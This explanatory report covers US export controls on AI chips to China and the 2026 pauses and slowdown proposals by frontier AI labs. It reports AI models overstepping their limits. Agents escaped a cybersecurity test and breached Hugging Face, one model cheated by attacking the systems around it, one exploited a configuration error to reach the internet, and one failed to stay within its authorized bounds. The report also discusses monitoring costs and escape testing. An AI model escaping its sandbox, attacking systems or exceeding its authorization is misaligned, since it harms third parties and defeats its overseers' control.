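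The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers. The parent, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, had started buying chips well before the controls. By mid-2022 it owned more than 10,000 A100s, when only four other companies in China had that many.

Some of DeepSeek's ingenuity looks like a response to the American rule. V3's designers worked hard to reduce and speed up data exchange between chips, which Nvidia had slowed in the H800 to comply with the rule. The analyst Ben Thompson noted that they had set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this communication. Engineers with H100s would have had much less reason to do so.

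Other savings probably had little to do with the controls. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, an approach Noam Shazeer and others at Google described in 2017. High-Flyer's engineers were already used to making hardware run faster, because high-frequency traders make money when their computers react a few billionths of a second sooner. CSIS found that DeepSeek's gains fitted the existing trend in efficiency and that American companies had already made some of the same discoveries without publishing them.

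Efficient methods don't remove the advantage of having more chips. Dario Amodei has argued that companies put whatever they save through efficiency into training smarter models. American labs began adapting DeepSeek's published techniques within weeks, so any efficiency that the controls prompted in China soon helped developers with far more computing power.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, saw the scarcity of chips as a hindrance rather than a benefit. In a July 2024 interview he said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He said this half a year before R1 made DeepSeek famous, when he had little reason to excuse a failure. DeepSeek has repeatedly called limited computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model.

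DeepSeek's attempt to switch to Chinese hardware supports him. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still ran most of its existing models on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. DeepSeek adapted V4, which it released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips. It is less clear which chips it used to train the model, but in February an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to export to China.

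Scarcity may have changed the priorities of Chinese AI more than its methods. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies and officials concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and machines that act in the physical world, while American labs put more effort into reaching AGI. He attributed this to limited computing power and capital, and to the government's preferences. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, also mentions export restrictions and tighter financing. The controls are therefore one of several causes, and China's 2017 plan had already stressed using AI throughout the economy.

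### Whether the controls built a Chinese chip industry

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued against the controls on the grounds that keeping American companies out of China gives the chip market to Chinese competitors. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

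China wanted its own chips long before October 2022. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 program the next year. Huawei was already designing Ascend chips when the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020. The Chinese government would have kept spending heavily on domestic chips even without a ban on Nvidia chips.

The Chinese government's subsidies had produced little competition for Nvidia because Chinese AI companies generally preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and had better software. The controls gave Huawei buyers who had no better option, and those buyers helped it find and fix faults. This is probably the largest effect of the controls on the direction of Chinese AI, and it happened much sooner than it would have with subsidies alone.

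The controls on machines and memory worked against this effect by limiting how many chips Huawei could make. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand even in China, so selling American chips there takes little business from it. Huawei's designs reflect these limits. It reduced each die in the 950 from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC's process produces too many defective large dies. It also appears to have used slower, more common memory in one version, the 950PR, and reserved high-bandwidth memory for another. To make up for weak chips, Huawei connects 384 of them in a single system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

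By early 2026 CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing enough ordinary low-power memory, which is unrestricted, for hundreds of thousands of Huawei's chips, but very little of the restricted high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese company can together supply enough high-bandwidth memory for about 240,000 Huawei chips in 2026. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make in any country, so the controls can't explain all of the difference. But Chinese manufacturers have not replaced foreign suppliers of it as quickly as Nvidia's argument would suggest.

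Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York made a more formal comparison between American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls and suppliers whose customers had not. Their study covers export controls in general, not just those on AI chips. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the rules didn't cover. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell. The economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business with customers in the United States or friendly countries. The study is good evidence that controls separate the two economies and hurt American sellers, as Nvidia says, but it didn't measure whether Chinese AI became better or worse.

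### What the reversals can test

The ban on the H20 lasted only from April to July 2025, so the market can be compared with and without it. If Chinese buyers had been ready to switch to Huawei, they should have done so during the ban. Many instead bought smuggled American chips, worth more than $1 billion in about three months according to the Financial Times. Nvidia's B200, a far better chip than the H20, was the most sought after. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted the ban. At least in the short run, the ban increased smuggling, though Huawei was also selling nearly everything it could make.

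The H200 decision should have been a better test of Huang's argument, since it allowed China to buy chips that Huawei couldn't match for about two years. One forecaster expected legal H200s to supply around 60% of the computing China acquired in 2026. McGuire calculated that three million of them would give China more computing in a year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Even the nearly 900,000 chips that Washington approved have about as much processing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026, but Beijing kept most of them out.

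McGuire had thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That explanation looks weaker now, because Beijing kept restricting imports after the United States offered a much better chip. Beijing might still be holding out for Blackwell chips, which Nvidia also wanted to sell. More likely, Chinese officials are willing to accept slower AI progress for a few years in return for a domestic chip industry.

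This undermines the hope that American sales would hold Huawei back, but the controls may still have helped create Huawei's market. Beijing may have become so determined because the United States had shown in 2022 that it could cut off the supply at any time, and lifting a ban doesn't restore the confidence that buyers had before it. We can therefore learn from the reversals what happens when the United States relaxes its controls after three years, but very little about what China would have done if the United States had never imposed them.

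The rule on foreign data centres is the most promising test so far of how the controls affect the pace of AI development. It could remove about a quarter of China's computing within three months without reducing American labs' supply. Reuters reported that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had missed its November release date for GLM-5.5 and might not release the model until early 2027 or later. Another, Moonshot, has given up a $150 million deal to lease computing capacity in Indonesia. On the calculation above, losing a quarter of their computing would delay Chinese developers by one to two more months, too short a time to distinguish from an ordinary release delay. The evidence would be convincing only if several Chinese labs fell behind together in 2027 and those that had rented the most computing abroad fell furthest behind. Even then, pauses at American labs could hide the effect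 by slowing the leaders at the same time.

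## Decisions to pause or hold back in 2026

By 2026 no AI company stayed ahead of the others for long. GPT-4 had led for about a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median leading model held first place for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put models that anyone can download about four months behind the best closed models, though the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

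These figures suggest that if any one company had disappeared in 2026, a rival would have matched its best model within weeks. In 2020 the wait for something like GPT-3 would probably have been one to two years. But the seven-week median was measured while the leading company was still operating, and the true delay could be longer. The companies hire one another's staff, study one another's products and set their budgets partly by what the others spend, so removing one might slow the rest. The median can also understate how long rivals took to catch up, because it includes cases where a company replaced its own leading model before any rival had matched it.

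A company can also be further ahead than the public knows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). He had an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but if he is right, Anthropic was much harder to replace early that year than the index suggests.

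A model's general capability score is also a poor guide to how it will behave. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which models faced very hard cybersecurity tasks and had the chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra, a more capable model, never tried. Replacing one model with another of equal or higher capability could therefore lead to very different behavior.

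### A promise that depends on being ahead

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic weakened its scaling policy's promise to stop training if its protections fell behind. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition makes sense if companies are replaceable. A company that is level with its rivals would delay AI very little by stopping, and might give the lead to a less careful company. But if every company adopted the same condition and all were about level, none would ever have to stop, however dangerous their models became. With a median lead of seven weeks, Anthropic would seldom have to pause under its new policy. According to Amodei, though, Anthropic had a large lead in the month it changed the policy, and gave up part of that lead by holding back Mythos.

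In June Anthropic made another conditional offer, to slow down if all its rivals did. The critic at Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is roughly level with competitors that keep going, which is its usual position.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to attack well-protected computers without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains what the company stopped:

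- Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

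OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some small experiments but was preparing to release Astra, which reached its first customers that week. The August pause therefore delayed one stage of OpenAI's work by a few weeks.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the work it monitors. If this applied to all of its computing, the company would have a sixth less for everything else. With computing growing fourfold a year, making up the loss would take about seven weeks. The real delay must be shorter, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its work in this way.

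Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's example at first. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which noted that neither company was stopping. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the frontier looked "sort of paused" anyway, without any formal agreement. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. But it had reasons to pause even if OpenAI had carried on, because it had found that its own models had broken into outside organizations during tests. The two companies may have been reacting to the same kind of danger, with neither influencing the other.

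OpenAI's second pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

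Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. It could not have built the model in response, so the release would have happened without the pause too. OpenAI's customers had a strong new alternative while OpenAI's researchers were looking for security holes.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within its limits.

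Two days after the report, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, at first for a restricted group of users. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google had released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google must have been working on Argon long before it could have known of OpenAI's decision, so customers were going to get a new frontier model that autumn whether or not OpenAI released one.

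OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra probably had little effect on the pace of AI, but outsiders can't compare the model with Google's Argon to see whether Argon was an adequate substitute. If OpenAI's researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling its release would have slowed their work much less than a training pause. The effect on direction is easier to see, since a model that exceeded its instructions did not reach the public in October.

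### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had caused the delay.

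Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic was still doing smaller-scale research, which would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. But it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so its customers already had new models.

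Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule. It still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus would be legally risky. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher on technology and democracy, had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's August announcement, calling it "the case for safety by press release" (tbreak).

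Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, the delay matters more to Anthropic than to the field: OpenAI was training again and Google was releasing new models, so either could easily make the next advance. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article, Yahoo Finance expects that the effects might appear in the second half of 2027 if the delay extends past January.

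Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

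The researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so the time they lose depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model makes research 30% faster, Anthropic could do 14 days' work in about 11, so a 14-day wait would set it back about three days. A 90-day wait would set it back about three weeks, or 72 days if the new model made research five times faster. The rule therefore has little effect when AI helps researchers only a little, and its effect grows as AI speeds up its own development. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

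### The case for slowing down together

In late July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It initially had 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories expected AI to take over more of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development, because they believed the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so (Fortune, 2026).

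Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the letter and reads it as a request to prepare for future coordination. Its signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the argument behind the letter is that no company or country can slow the field alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everybody stopped.

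Amodei went further on 12 September, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the companies must slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him, because he thought a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months.

He had thought that a pause made little sense when people called for one in 2023. The models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling more dangerous ones. He thinks current models can teach them a great deal, and that "an extra year or two" of research on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

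1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Within nine hours that Saturday, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Amodei's example evidently influenced a rival, as his theory of a race to the top predicts, but the promised practice does little to slow a lab down. No company is known to have paused training because another one had.

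On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards at one level before moving to the next. According to a Chinese article from UA.News, they did not explain what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants both steps written into law, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

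The same essay admits that being the leading company "also accelerates the field", and that a company can set an example for others without leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses these admissions to argue that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too. If he is right, Anthropic could also show restraint on its own by staying slightly behind its rivals. It would lose influence and revenue, but it wouldn't need anyone else's agreement.

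### Two matched labs and a three-month pause

Suppose labs A and B are equally advanced, and each makes one month's progress per month. Lab A then pauses for three months. If B works independently, the best available model keeps improving on schedule, and the only change is that A falls three months behind. But if B normally gets half its progress from A's research, products and former staff, B advances by only a month and a half during the pause, and the best available model ends up a month and a half behind schedule. If both labs pause, the best available model improves only when someone else overtakes them.

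The best lab outside the agreement therefore limits how much the others can delay the frontier by pausing. Open models are about four months behind the frontier, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how far behind schedule the frontier is when the pause ends.

| Who pauses | What the others do | Delay at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
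| A, for 3 months | B works independently | None |
| A, for 3 months | B loses half its usual progress | 1.5 months |
| A and B, for 3 months | An outsider starts 4 months behind | 3 months |
| A and B, for 12 months | An outsider starts 4 months behind | 4 months |
| A and B, for 12 months | An outsider starts 7 months behind | 7 months |
| A and B, for 12 months | An outsider starts 7 months behind and works at half speed | 12 months |

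In the fourth and fifth rows, the outsider reaches the old frontier during the year and then moves it forward at the normal rate. In the last row, the outsider would need 14 months to catch up, so the whole pause counts as delay.

The calculation supports the claim that joint restraint does more than one lab's restraint, but it shows that a few American companies probably couldn't gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. They would gain four to seven months, unless their followers depended heavily on copying them or something else held the followers back. This explains why his plan includes both talks with China and strict export controls. The calculation also makes one lab's restraint look slightly better than its critics suggest, because labs that copy one another aren't fully independent.

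After the pause, the companies could make up part of the delay, because chips would have accumulated and small experiments would have continued. Some of the benefit would remain, since they would have had more time to learn how to control the models they already had.

The government imposed the closest thing to joint restraint in 2026. It froze Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to enforce export controls, Fortune reported. Officials then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers. Both companies faced limits because of what their models could do, so neither could gain much by being less careful than the other. The limits applied to access, however, and both companies could keep training models.

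### Objections to a slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back in 2026 without any agreement, which supports him to some extent. But most of their known pauses lasted a few weeks, and Amodei is asking for much more. A company that can pause on its own to fix a security hole may still be unable to pause for a year of safety research while its rivals keep training.

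President Trump has said he will never "stifle" AI and that the country will not slow down. In September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which sets no limit on the pace of development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which leading companies write rules that protect them from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said Amodei had not explained who would keep the regulators in check.

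Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he hasn't said how near a company would have to be. Until someone defines that, smaller companies have reason to worry. The economist Alex Tabarrok has replied that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public, where business has less power. Both sides also have money at stake. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down would suit the labs because each new model costs more than the last, while Jensen Huang, who opposes a slowdown, would sell fewer chips.

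The administration's opposition matters because competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Companies can therefore take Amodei's first step alone, but they need the government's help with the second.

One objection to American restraint is that it would let Chinese companies catch up. If American labs are seven months ahead and Chinese labs keep working at full speed, a three-month pause by all the American labs would leave them four months ahead, and a one-year pause would leave them five months behind. The objection is therefore weak against a short pause but strong against a long one that China doesn't join. Amodei accepts much of it and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. But he and Mowshowitz both think the United States has other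 ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but they have not agreed on any limits on training.
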